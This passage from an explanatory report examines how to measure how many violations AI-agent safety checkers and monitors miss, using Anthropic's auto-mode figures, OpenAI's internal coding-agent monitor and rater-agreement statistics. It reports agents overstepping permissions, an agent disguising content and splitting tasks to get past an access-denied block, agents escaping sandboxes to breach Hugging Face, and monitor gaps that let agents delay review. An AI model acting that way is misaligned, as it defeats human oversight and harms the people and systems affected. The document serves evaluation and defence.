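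### The team's own definition, and a checker that keeps changing

The people who write a checker's rules often also decide which test cases count as violations. Suppose they identify 100 violations and the checker flags 80 of them. Outside raters then find 30 more violations among the cases the team considered acceptable. Because the checker follows the team's rules, it flags only six of those 30. Recall falls from 80% to 86/130, or 66%.

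The team can also underestimate the checker's reliability if it defines violations too broadly, because outsiders might judge some of the supposed misses harmless. An overestimate seems more likely, since the same misunderstanding can affect both the checker's instructions and the labels used to score it. Blind ratings by people outside the team address this because they don't depend on the team's reading of the rule or on the checker's verdicts.

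It is harder to tell whether changes to the checker make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a checker flags 18 of the first 30 incidents, the team rewrites it, and the new version flags 27 of the next 30. The combined recall is 75%, but the old version scored 60% and the new one 90%. In this case, the combined figure understates the current checker's recall.

Many teams also add each missed case to the test set and revise the checker until it passes. The score on the set then climbs towards 100% whether or not the checker gets better at catching violations nobody has found yet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and OpenAI uses them alongside monitoring and adversarial audits. When the agent moves to a new model, it may also commit kinds of violations that the old model never did, so recall can fall even if the checker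 stays the same.

### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

Anthropic's March 2026 results for auto mode come with enough detail to see how these problems work in practice:

| Test set | Cases | Rate measured | Quick first pass | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
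| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic gathered the 52 examples from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, though Anthropic doesn't specify who or what flagged it. Both routes depend on someone or something noticing the action. Users approve nearly all requests, which is some reason to think that refusals catch mainly the obvious cases.

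The 52 cases were not a held-out set either. Anthropic tuned the first pass to have higher recall on them than the second pass, and also used them to decide what information the classifier should receive. Adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made performance worse. Showing the classifier only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested, so Anthropic rejected that design. Because Anthropic did not simply keep the variant with the highest recall, luck probably contributed less to the 17% than to the winning score in the 20-version example.

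A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about nine misses, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The first pass's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the second pass removes about 95% of the first pass's false flags but also clears about one in nine of the violations the first pass caught.

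The test on synthetic leaks is much more precise, since its 57 misses in 1,000 give an interval of about 4% to 7%. But it covers only leaks, such as posting sensitive data to a website, pushing code to an untrusted destination or putting passwords in a web address. These are probably easier to judge than the real cases the check missed. Sending secrets to an unknown server looks wrong almost regardless of what the user said, whereas most of the real misses involved the harder question of what the user had permitted.

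The false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 calls is about 40 false flags, and if the calls are independent, the confidence interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic doesn't say who labelled the calls, or whether anyone did. If nobody labelled them and every flag counted as false, any justified flags would make the rate look slightly too high, which is fairly harmless. If the classifier's developers reviewed the flags knowing the verdicts, they may have accepted some doubtful ones as correct, which would make the rate look too low.

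It is also unclear whether the sample includes calls that skip the classifier, such as file reads. Including them would lower the false-positive rate. Even so, the estimate of the false-positive rate is more reliable than that of the miss rate, because a team can sample harmless calls without waiting for someone to notice a problem.

Because of these uncertainties, the true miss rate in ordinary use is unknown. The selection of cases and the tuning both suggest that it is higher than 17%. The miss rate on AmPermBench is much higher, but this is only weak support for that conclusion because the benchmark deliberately uses targets that are easy to confuse.

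### OpenAI's comparison with employee reports

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they end. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others they had not reported, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

The monitor's recall on the reported cases was 100%, but the account doesn't give the number of reports. If there were ten, catching them all would still be compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%. With 100 reports, the bound would be 3%. Either bound would apply only to the kinds of violations that employees notice and report. The additional incidents show that employees missed some violations that the monitor caught, and there is no count of those that both missed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could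 not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the monitor.

OpenAI also reported that in five months and tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own red-teaming. No real session triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming, but a monitor that could not recognise scheming would also have raised no alerts for it. The monitor did achieve a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI noted that the test is easier than real use in several respects.

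A team can also misjudge its coverage. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic was outside its monitor's reach. METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI risk organisations, tested the system in July and August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor skipped the points at which an agent's history is condensed to save space. The monitor also started only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay review for as long as it kept working. The 10% estimate is about a hundred times OpenAI's published figure, though the periods differ and the March figure may have been right at the time.

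### The Hugging Face replay

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a much larger monitoring system that the company built up after the Hugging Face incident. To test it, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI said it believed the warning would have given its staff time to interrupt the activity.

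The replay is a good regression test, which checks that a system can now handle a known past failure, but it can't provide a recall figure. OpenAI chose the incident because it was already famous inside the company, and expanded the monitoring in response to it, so it wasn't a random draw from all violations. Even if it had been, catching one out of one would show only that recall is probably above 5%, since a monitor with 5% recall would catch a random violation one time in twenty.

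The replay also contains no harmless sessions, so it can't measure the false-positive rate. A monitor that raised an alert on every session would have passed. OpenAI says that false alarms prevent it from keeping round-the-clock alerts on for all its workloads.

The replay also does not show how much strengthening the monitors helped. No such monitors were running during the original evaluation, so the replay compares having monitors with having none. If OpenAI was right in August that its existing production guardrails would have detected the behaviour, switching them on would have been enough to detect it, and the newer parts can at most have made the alert faster or more reliable.

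An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The June alert did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI said in October that only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour, and that other alerts are limited to working hours or switched off. A warning sent on a Friday evening could go unread for more than 30 hours.

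An incident in September is better evidence, because nobody knew about it in advance. During a training run, a model exploited a mistake in how DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, was set up and reached the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. So the monitors can catch a new escape, and people sometimes respond quickly. But the incident can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because OpenAI knows of it through a monitor's alert, and a monitor's recall on incidents found this way is always 100%. OpenAI has published no detection rates for the new system, and no outside group has published a validation of the replay.

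### How large the bias is in medicine

Medical researchers have studied for decades how the design of an evaluation affects a test's apparent accuracy. One common design, called case-control, takes patients with a confirmed disease from one group and people without it from another. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity (the medical term for recall). The people without the disease tend to be unusually healthy, which makes false positives look rarer than they are. Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode has the same form, with known violations from one source and ordinary tool calls from another.

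In a review published in 1999, Lijmer and colleagues measured the effect across 184 studies of diagnostic tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the two error rates in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = (TP / FN) / (FP / TN)

The ratio was about three times as high in case-control studies as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). It was 1.3 times as high when the people deciding the true diagnosis knew the test's result as when they did not.

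A threefold inflation makes a large difference to recall. A reported recall of 80% means four catches for every miss. If the true ratio were a third of that, there would be 1.33 catches for every miss, a recall of 57%. This assumes that all of the inflation is in recall and none in the false-positive rate.

A later analysis of 487 studies found an effect in the same direction, but with less certainty. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy people had a ratio 4.9 times as high, but only five studies had this design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. In studies that did not enrol patients consecutively, the ratio was 1.5 times as high, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.1. This smaller effect may be more relevant to incident logs, because a set of violations that people happened to notice is also a non-consecutive sample.

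Results for individual diseases are mixed. In *A Systematic Review of High Quality Diagnostic Tests for Chagas Disease*, sensitivity was 96% in the weaker studies and 80% in the better-designed ones, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change after excluding four studies with separate control groups. But only five studies remained, and their pooled sensitivity of 80% had an interval from 59% to 92%, so a sizeable bias could have gone undetected.

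The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to AI checkers than their size. Studies with different designs may also differ in other ways, and developing a blood test differs from rewriting a prompt twenty times. Anthropic's harmless cases were ordinary work, not examples chosen to be easy, so the part of the medical bias that affects false positives may be largely absent.

### What development evidence is good for

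Real incidents have an advantage over invented ones because an agent actually did these things in the course of its work. Anthropic found a miss rate of 17% on real cases, which it called "the honest number". Its synthetic leaks alone would have given 5.7%. A model may also recognise an artificial test and behave differently, a concern OpenAI has about its own fixed tests. The realism of real incidents is a reason to keep them in the evaluation, though it doesn't remove the bias that comes from people noticing some incidents and not others.

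Development evidence is also good at revealing kinds of failure. One confirmed miss proves that a checker can fail in that way, even if nobody counted how many cases it checked. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. Its staff also discovered the classifier's trouble with consent by reading the misses, and they could not have found it from the miss rate alone.

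OpenAI learned something similar from its March monitor. After meeting an "Access is denied" error, one agent tried to get around it by disguising suspicious content and splitting a task into steps that each looked innocent. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this, so it rewrote them. Such incidents then became less frequent, although they did not stop. OpenAI could make this useful improvement without knowing the monitor's recall.

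Some failures are discovered only in real use. OpenAI makes this point when describing a method that uses reasoning models to look for subtle signs in users' reactions that something has gone wrong, even when the users haven't realised it. The method finds violations that people don't report, but it still depends on the user reacting in some way.

Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) note in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that medical researchers accept case-control studies, a weaker design, for the very first evaluation of a test. They had to use one to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school because so few of the children had the condition. Developers of agent checkers have a similar problem, since dangerous actions are rare and collecting even 52 takes time. A team can reasonably publish a first estimate from such cases if it also reports how it found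 them, how many versions of the checker it scored on them and how wide the interval is. The incidents can then serve as models for planted violations, preferably written by people who did not help tune the checker.

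## Why the reference labels need independent human raters

A team that replaces its incident log with a better sample still has to decide who supplies the reference labels. Independent raters are people who did not build the checker, do not see its verdict and do not see each other's labels. Each condition prevents a different error, and published studies often meet only one or two.

### Three kinds of independence

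Raters who are independent of the developer keep the team's misreading of its own rule, discussed in the previous section, out of the labels. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, faced a similar problem when they studied which safeguards were needed at 496 places where open-source agent programs call a language model. They argue that an analyst who reads the code first tends to inherit its omissions, so they had a language-model agent derive the safeguards from a description of each call's purpose, without seeing the code. Human reviewers checked the result under the same restriction. The programs failed to meet 63% of the constraints identified this way. A list based on the code would probably have shown fewer gaps.

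Raters need to work without seeing the checker's verdict because people drift towards an answer they have already seen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked unaided, while others saw a language model's suggested tags. People with suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the mix of labels significantly. Scoring the models against those labels significantly raised their measured performance. Conversation themes are more subjective than most safety rules, so the effect may be weaker for questions such as whether an agent deleted the wrong file. Still, the medical studies described earlier found a bias in the same direction when the people deciding the diagnosis knew the test's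 result.

Agreement between raters is informative when they label cases independently. If one rater can see the other's labels, agreement may show only that one deferred to the other. Separate labels also show which cases the written rule doesn't settle.

### How a shared blind spot inflates recall

The argument for independent raters has three premises:

1. The reference labels determine how many violations count in the denominator of recall.
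2. If the checker and the rater both miss a violation, the case gets the label "harmless" and the miss counts as a correct pass.
3. Raters who share the checker's rubric, verdicts or training are more likely to miss the violations that it misses.

If all three hold, measured recall is higher than true recall. Suppose there are 100 violations and the checker catches 70. A rater using the same rubric recognises those 70 and only 5 of the other 30. The reference then contains 75 violations, so measured recall is 70 out of 75, or 93%, while true recall is 70%.

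Missing a quarter of the violations would not by itself cause this error. If another rater also recognised 75 violations but made mistakes unrelated to the checker's, that rater would recognise about three-quarters of both the 70 caught violations and the 30 missed ones, and measured recall would be the correct 70%. The relation given earlier for noticed incidents applies here too, with "recognised by the rater" in place of "noticed". For the first rater, the covariance is 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.175, and dividing it by the 75% recognised gives the inflation of 23 percentage points.

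*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a similar calculation for a blood test with a true sensitivity of 80%, measured against a reference test that finds only half of the real cases. If the two tests' errors are independent, the measured sensitivity is still 80%. If the tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 in people who have the disease, it rises to 96%.

The third premise has direct evidence when the rater is a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges systematically inflated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. False flags can be credited in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that some citations labelled "invented" in their benchmark referred to real papers. In one part of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged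 19 of 27 such papers, and under the original labels those false flags would have counted as catches.

Human raters can also share a checker's blind spots. In the paired tasks described earlier, a harmful command and a harmless one have identical text, so a person reading only the command would do no better than the checker. Raters therefore need more information than the checker had, such as a record of what changed after the command ran.

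Independence also doesn't stop raters from labelling harmless cases as violations, which lowers measured recall. Take the earlier example of 100,000 actions, of which 100 are violations and the checker catches 80. If raters mistake 1% of the harmless actions for violations, they add 999 false ones to the reference. The checker flags about 5 of those, so its measured recall is 85 out of 1,099, or 8%, instead of 80%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that reference errors unrelated to a classifier's own errors usually make it look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. When violations are rare, someone should therefore recheck every case that a rater labels as a violation.

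### A rating protocol

A sound procedure has eight steps:

1. **Write the definition.** It states what counts as a violation, whether the unit is an action or a session, and how to treat borderline cases.
2. **Run a pilot.** Raters label a small batch, discuss where they disagreed and revise the wording. The pilot cases don't count towards the result.
3. **Freeze the guidelines.** The checker's version and settings should be fixed at the same time, so that nobody can adjust either to improve the score.
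4. **Sample flagged and unflagged cases.** Rating only the flags gives precision but can't reveal a miss. How many unflagged cases to rate depends on how rare violations are.
5. **Hide the verdicts.** Raters receive the cases in random order, with nothing that shows which ones the checker flagged.
6. **Use two raters.** Both label every case, separately.
7. **Adjudicate.** A third person settles each disagreement by the written definition, and the evaluators keep the original labels so that they can report agreement.
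8. **Weight the results.** Each rated case counts for the number of cases it represents in the full set.

In August 2026, Yan's *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* followed most of these steps. The study covers CLAUDE.md files, in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions for a project. A program searched 481 public files and extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" or "never". Claude Sonnet 5 then classified each passage by whether it was a security rule and whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce it. The same method can test a safety checker, although this classifier isn't one.

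Two security practitioners labelled 180 passages without seeing the classifier's answers or each other's. The sample contained 60 passages from each of three groups:

| Classifier's verdict | Passages | Rated | Passages each rated one represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a security rule | 3,791 | 60 | 63.18 |
| Security rule without a matching control | 726 | 60 | 12.10 |
| Security rule with a matching control | 144 | 60 | 2.40 |

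The classifier's precision was 0.894 on the security question and 0.350 on the controls question. It often counted a control as a match for a rule because the control could block the command in the rule, even if the control couldn't check the rule's condition. For example, a permission rule can block the command that publishes a software package, but it can't allow publishing only when the developer is making a release.

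Applying the weights lowers the estimated recall on the security question from 95% to 67%. The published figures imply that the raters confirmed about 110 of the 120 passages that the classifier had labelled as security rules, and found about six more rules among the 60 it had rejected. A simple count gives a recall of 110/116, but those six passages represent about 379 in the full set. Because the weighted estimate depends heavily on so few passages, its 95% interval is wide, from 52% to 87%.

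On the question of controls, the classifier's measured recall was 100% because the raters found no match that it had missed, but its true recall could be below 60%. By the rule of three, finding no matches in 60 passages is consistent with matches in up to 5% of the middle group, or about 36 passages. The precision of 0.350 implies that the classifier found only about 50 true matches.

The written definition mattered even more than the sampling. Under the strict standard, which required a control to cover the whole rule, 4.4% of security rules had a match. One annotator also coded the sample under a looser standard and found matches for 14.3% of rules, close to the classifier's 16.6%. A study with a single rater who read the question loosely would have seemed to confirm the classifier.

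The study's raters were not independent of the developer. A note on the use of AI attributes the manual labels to the paper's human authors. The raters and the classifier also relied on the same table of Claude Code's controls, and a later audit found that one entry was backwards, another was imprecise and a relevant feature was missing. Yan concluded that none of this would have changed a label. But the raters' agreement could not have exposed the errors, because every rater would have repeated them.

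### Why agreement is hard to measure when violations are rare

Two raters can agree often just because nearly every case is harmless. Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that tries to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each gave as many flags as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

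Suppose two raters each flag 2 of 100 items as violations and never flag the same one. Their agreement is high, at 96%, only because neither flagged the other 96 items. Their chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9608) / 0.0392, or about −0.02.

Kappa correctly signals a problem here, but it is very unstable. If the raters had flagged one item in common, kappa would have risen to 0.49. If one of them had flagged nothing, it would have been exactly 0, however careful both had been. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports such zeros for tasks where one annotator gave every item the same label.

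Some researchers therefore use another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories it is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters flag. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this value can't exceed 0.5. When violations are rare it is close to zero, so AC1 is close to the raw agreement. That makes it stable, but it can also hide a complete failure to agree on violations, as these invented cases show:

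| Items flagged by each rater, out of 100 | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 50% |
| 50 | 48 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 96% |

The last column answers the question that matters for recall: when one rater calls a case a violation, how often does the other agree? If a is the number of items that both flag, and b and c are the numbers that only one or the other flags, then

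agreement on violations = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Weng and colleagues had the same problem when two reviewers judged whether each of 537 descriptions was free of implementation details. The reviewers judged that nearly all were, and their AC1 was 0.92 while their kappa was 0.33. The study reports both figures but relies on AC1, because kappa can be low when labels are this skewed, even if agreement is nearly perfect. If the two reviewers rejected descriptions at similar rates, the figures imply that they agreed on about 93% of all descriptions. But they would have both rejected only about 11 and disagreed on about 38, so their agreement on the faulty ones was under 40%. The high AC1 therefore reflects how often they agreed overall, but is a poor guide to whether they could recognise a fault.

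Kappa and AC1 also measure different things. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't apply to AC1.

Evaluators should therefore publish a, b, c and the number of items that neither rater flagged, along with the agreement on violations. Readers can calculate any other agreement statistic from those counts. Yan reports agreement on matches separately, at 0.91. The raters agreed on 111 of 115 rules overall, with a kappa of 0.89 and an AC1 of 0.95. These figures are all high, so the raters mostly agreed even on the matches, which were rare.

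### Could language models do the rating?

Reference labels need independent human raters, even though human rating is slow and expensive and language models already do much of this work, as Claude Opus did in AmPermBench. Agreement on a label among models from several companies doesn't remove that need.

Kim and colleagues tested this idea on 132 citations. Eighty were invented and came from real incidents. The other 52 were real papers that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as invented until an audit against bibliographic databases corrected the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the citations without seeing the labels. Their majority vote was right on 97.5% of the invented citations but only 32.7% of the real papers, so it would have repeated most of the labelling errors that the audit had fixed.

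The 32.7% overstates how badly models judge real papers in general, since the benchmark's original labelling process had already got these 52 wrong. The scoring also counted "uncertain" as "invented", which may help explain why Gemini did worst of the three, although it had wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine citations in the main benchmark. Even so, an evaluator who used this vote as the reference would have credited a checker for calling real papers invented.

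Newer models are more accurate but still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On a general test set, the models were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. On a safety test set, accuracy was 71% and the correlation 0.60. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

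effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.60 provide 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4, independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families together provided about two independent votes on three language-inference datasets with 100 human annotations per item. The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel.

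Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, because accurate models will all disagree with a wrong label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge went wrong in the same places, and it lists raters' unstated conventions as a possible cause. Evaluators should therefore look more closely at cases where models and people disagree, rather than assume the human label is correct.

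A model may be able to produce good reference labels, but agreement among models can't establish that it does. Somebody has to compare the model's labels with an independent source on the kinds of cases that matter. Models can also help without assigning labels, by searching unflagged cases for possible violations and passing these to human raters. If the raters also receive randomly chosen cases and can't tell which are which, the model's selection of a case won't sway them.

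### When people disagree

Human labels have errors too, and raters sometimes disagree so much that a developer may prefer to trust the checker. Gupta (2026) draws roughly this conclusion in *VERITYGATE*. VerityGate checks the explanations that a language model writes for credit-card recommendations. Each explanation comes with a list of the evidence, names and numbers it uses, and VerityGate tests whether these appear in the output of the program that made the recommendation.

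Three outside raters, who did not see the checker's verdicts, each judged whether 25 claims mentioned only names and numbers found in the evidence. The checker had accepted 10 and rejected 15. Any two raters agreed 74% of the time on average, but the raters' majority verdict matched the checker's on only 50% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.02. Gupta describes these results as "supporting, not undermining, the case for mechanical verification", because the raters disagreed with each other while the checker always gives the same verdict on the same input.

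Consistency is an advantage, but a checker can be consistent without being accurate, for example by rejecting every claim. The raters agreed with each other considerably more than with the checker, which suggests that they detected something the checker missed. On five claims, all three raters agreed with each other and disagreed with the checker. The checker had rejected four of these mainly because it compared numbers as text, so "2400.0" failed to match "2400.00". It had accepted the fifth because the model had listed no names or numbers for it to check, although the claim included a phrase that wasn't in the evidence.

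Gupta acknowledges both faults and says these five claims account for most of the gap between the raters and the checker. But 50% agreement on the 24 usable claims means 12 disagreements, so the five explain fewer than half. The study can't show whether the raters or the checker were right about the other seven, but it gives no reason to prefer the checker's verdict. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

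In another test, three raters examined 25 claims that VerityGate had rejected for citing the wrong type of evidence, and the majority supported 22 of the rejections. Because the sample contained no accepted claims, this result estimates precision but not recall. Two of the raters agreed on 88% of the claims but had a kappa of −0.06, because one disputed two rejections and the other disputed a different one. This resembles the invented example of two raters who never flag the same item.

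Raters often disagree because the rule is unclear, and more careful raters can't fix that. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, about a quarter of the faulty citations refer to real papers but get details such as the venue or authors wrong. The ICML conference's 2026 guidance doesn't count most such errors as hallucinated references, while ICLR's definition includes "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". When Kim and colleagues counted flags on these citations as false accusations, 16 of 20 checker configurations changed rank and a different one came first. They had labelled every citation by type of error, so they could recalculate the scores under either definition without new ratings.

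Dropping disputed cases usually makes a checker look better, because the clearest violations also tend to be the easiest to catch. Suppose two raters agree on 40 violations, of which the checker flags 36, and disagree on 20 more cases, of which it flags 6. Recall is 90% on the agreed violations, but 42/60, or 70%, if all the disputed cases count as violations. Adjudicating the disputed cases may give a figure between these, and reporting the range shows how much recall depends on how raters read the rule.

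### Facts that a program can check

Some labels don't require human judgment for each case. If the rule is that an agent must not delete a certain table, a program can check whether the table still exists after the session. Such a label takes little work to produce, is repeatable, and is unaffected by the agent's explanation. It can replace human rating if the recorded fact is enough to determine whether the rule was broken, the record is complete, and the program tests the fact correctly.

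VerityGate's trouble with "2400.0" shows how the last condition can fail even for simple arithmetic. Citation databases often fail the completeness condition. Kim and colleagues found that genuine papers are routinely missing from at least one of three large databases. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a paper doesn't exist, although a matching record is good evidence that it does. Because of these failures, people should still rate a sample of automatic labels, including some from each outcome.

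Many safety rules also depend on permission, which can't be determined from the state of a database. A log can show that an agent deleted a branch, but someone has to judge whether the user's request to "clean up" covered the deletion. An evaluator can use a program to establish what happened and ask raters only whether the user had authorised it.

### What developers can still contribute

Developers may reasonably object that outsiders don't know the system well enough to label its failures. An outside rater may not know that a harmless-looking setting controls a live service, or that an alarming command is routine in a particular company. Gupta excluded one group of claims from the first test because judging them required specialist knowledge. The checker had rejected these claims for citing the wrong type of evidence.

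But developers can share most of that knowledge with the raters without choosing the labels themselves. They can help write the definition, explain the system during the pilot and supply facts such as who owned a file. Once the raters have submitted their labels, developers can challenge individual ones with evidence, and the adjudicator can decide without knowing whether the checker flagged the case. Developers should challenge labels that favour the checker as readily as those that count against it, since correcting only the apparent misses would raise measured recall again.

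Raters can also be experts without being the checker's developers. A company could use security engineers from another team, although they would still work for a company with an interest in the result. A small team may have nobody else who understands the system, but it can still hide the checker's verdicts from the raters, have two people label separately, and disclose that both worked on the checker. Those steps would reduce anchoring and expose careless errors, but they would not reveal that the whole team had misread the rule in the same way.

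## Estimating missed violations in live traffic

Reviewers usually see only the cases a checker flagged, because someone has to decide what to do with those anyway. Their verdicts give the checker's precision. Even careful reviewers cannot measure its recall from these cases alone, because recall also depends on the violations among the cases the checker passed. The earlier figure for severe harm in flagged auto mode sessions likewise leaves out unflagged sessions, and Anthropic drew the flagged ones only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data.

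### How many unflagged cases to rate

Suppose a checker screens 1,000,000 actions and flags 5,000, and raters confirm 1,000 of the flags as violations. Precision is 20%. The false-positive rate is about 0.4% whether the checker missed ten violations or a thousand, because either way there are 4,000 false flags among almost a million harmless actions. Recall, however, depends heavily on the number of violations among the 995,000 unflagged actions. It would be 99% with 10 misses and 10% with 9,000, and the flagged actions would look the same in both cases.

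Raters can estimate how many violations the check missed by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged actions. If they review 2,000 and find no violations, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the violation rate. At that rate, the 995,000 unflagged actions could include up to about 1,490 missed violations. With 1,000 violations caught, recall could be as low as 1,000/2,490, or 40%.

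The same steps work for any numbers. Let T be the number of flags that raters confirmed, U the number of unflagged actions and n the number of unflagged actions that raters checked and found clean. Then

recall ≥ T / (T + 3U/n)

and the number of clean ratings needed to show a recall of at least R is

n ≈ 3 × (U / T) × R / (1 − R)

| Clean ratings | Missed violations, at most | Recall, at least |
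|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,490 | 40% |
| 12,000 | 250 | 80% |
| 27,000 | 110 | 90% |
| 57,000 | 52 | 95% |

If each rating takes a minute and two people rate every case, 57,000 cases take 1,900 hours. The number of ratings needed depends mainly on U/T, the number of unflagged actions for every confirmed violation, which is 995 here. A system with ten times the traffic and the same mix needs no larger sample, but if violations were ten times rarer, supporting the same claim would take about ten times as many ratings.

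A sample of that size will often contain a missed violation even when the checker's recall is as high as claimed. A checker with a true recall of 98% would have missed about 20 violations, and a random sample of 57,000 unflagged actions would include at least one of them about 70% of the time. With one violation in the sample, the evaluator needs about 90,000 ratings in total to support the same claim of 95% recall. Teams should therefore plan for more than the 57,000 ratings that are enough when the sample contains no violations.

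A small sample that contains a violation is hardly more informative than one that contains none. One violation among 2,000 gives an estimate of about 500 misses and a recall of 67%, but the exact 95% interval for recall runs from 27% to 99%. A team could spread the ratings over several months, and OpenAI says that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. But the checker may change in that time, in which case the pooled estimate would not describe any single version.

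The sample also has to include actions that skipped the classifier. In AmPermBench, these made up 51 of the 115 dangerous actions that got through, so an evaluator who sampled only actions the classifier had examined and allowed would have missed nearly half of the dangerous ones.

### Rating more cases where suspicion is higher

When raters check a random sample of unflagged actions, most of the actions they see are unsuspicious. An evaluator can usually get a more precise estimate from the same number of ratings by first grouping the actions by how suspicious they look, for example using the checker's score, the tool the agent used or whether the user later complained. Suppose this splits the 995,000 unflagged actions into 45,000 suspicious ones and 950,000 ordinary ones, and raters check 1,000 from each group.

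| | Suspicious | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged actions | 45,000 | 950,000 |
| Rated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions each rating represents | 45 | 950 |
| Violations found | 10 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 450 | 0 |
| Range of misses at 95% confidence | about 240 to 820 | up to 2,850 |

The ten violations imply 450 misses, so estimated recall is 1,000/1,450, or 69%. But the ordinary group, where raters found no violations, could contain another 2,850 misses, which would lower recall to 23%. If raters had found one violation in that group, it would have added 950 estimated misses and lowered estimated recall to 42%.

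Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the ordinary group, even though all the known misses are in the suspicious group. Suppose the evaluator can collect 44,000 more ratings. Using them on the suspicious group would cover it completely and settle its number of misses at, say, 450, but recall could still be anywhere from 23% to 69%. Using them on the ordinary group instead, and finding no violations, would lower the upper limit on its misses from 2,850 to about 63. Recall would then be between about 53% and 81%, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the suspicious group.

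With a fixed budget, survey statisticians divide the ratings among groups in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is a group's size and p is its violation rate. If the rate is 1% in the suspicious group and 0.01% in an ordinary group 20 times as large, about two-thirds of the ratings should go to the ordinary group. The rule depends on the violation rates the evaluator is trying to measure, so evaluators usually estimate them with a small pilot first.

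Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a finer version of this method, which Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of the views on the site went to content that breaks a policy. Instead of making two groups, the system gives every item its own chance of selection, in proportion to

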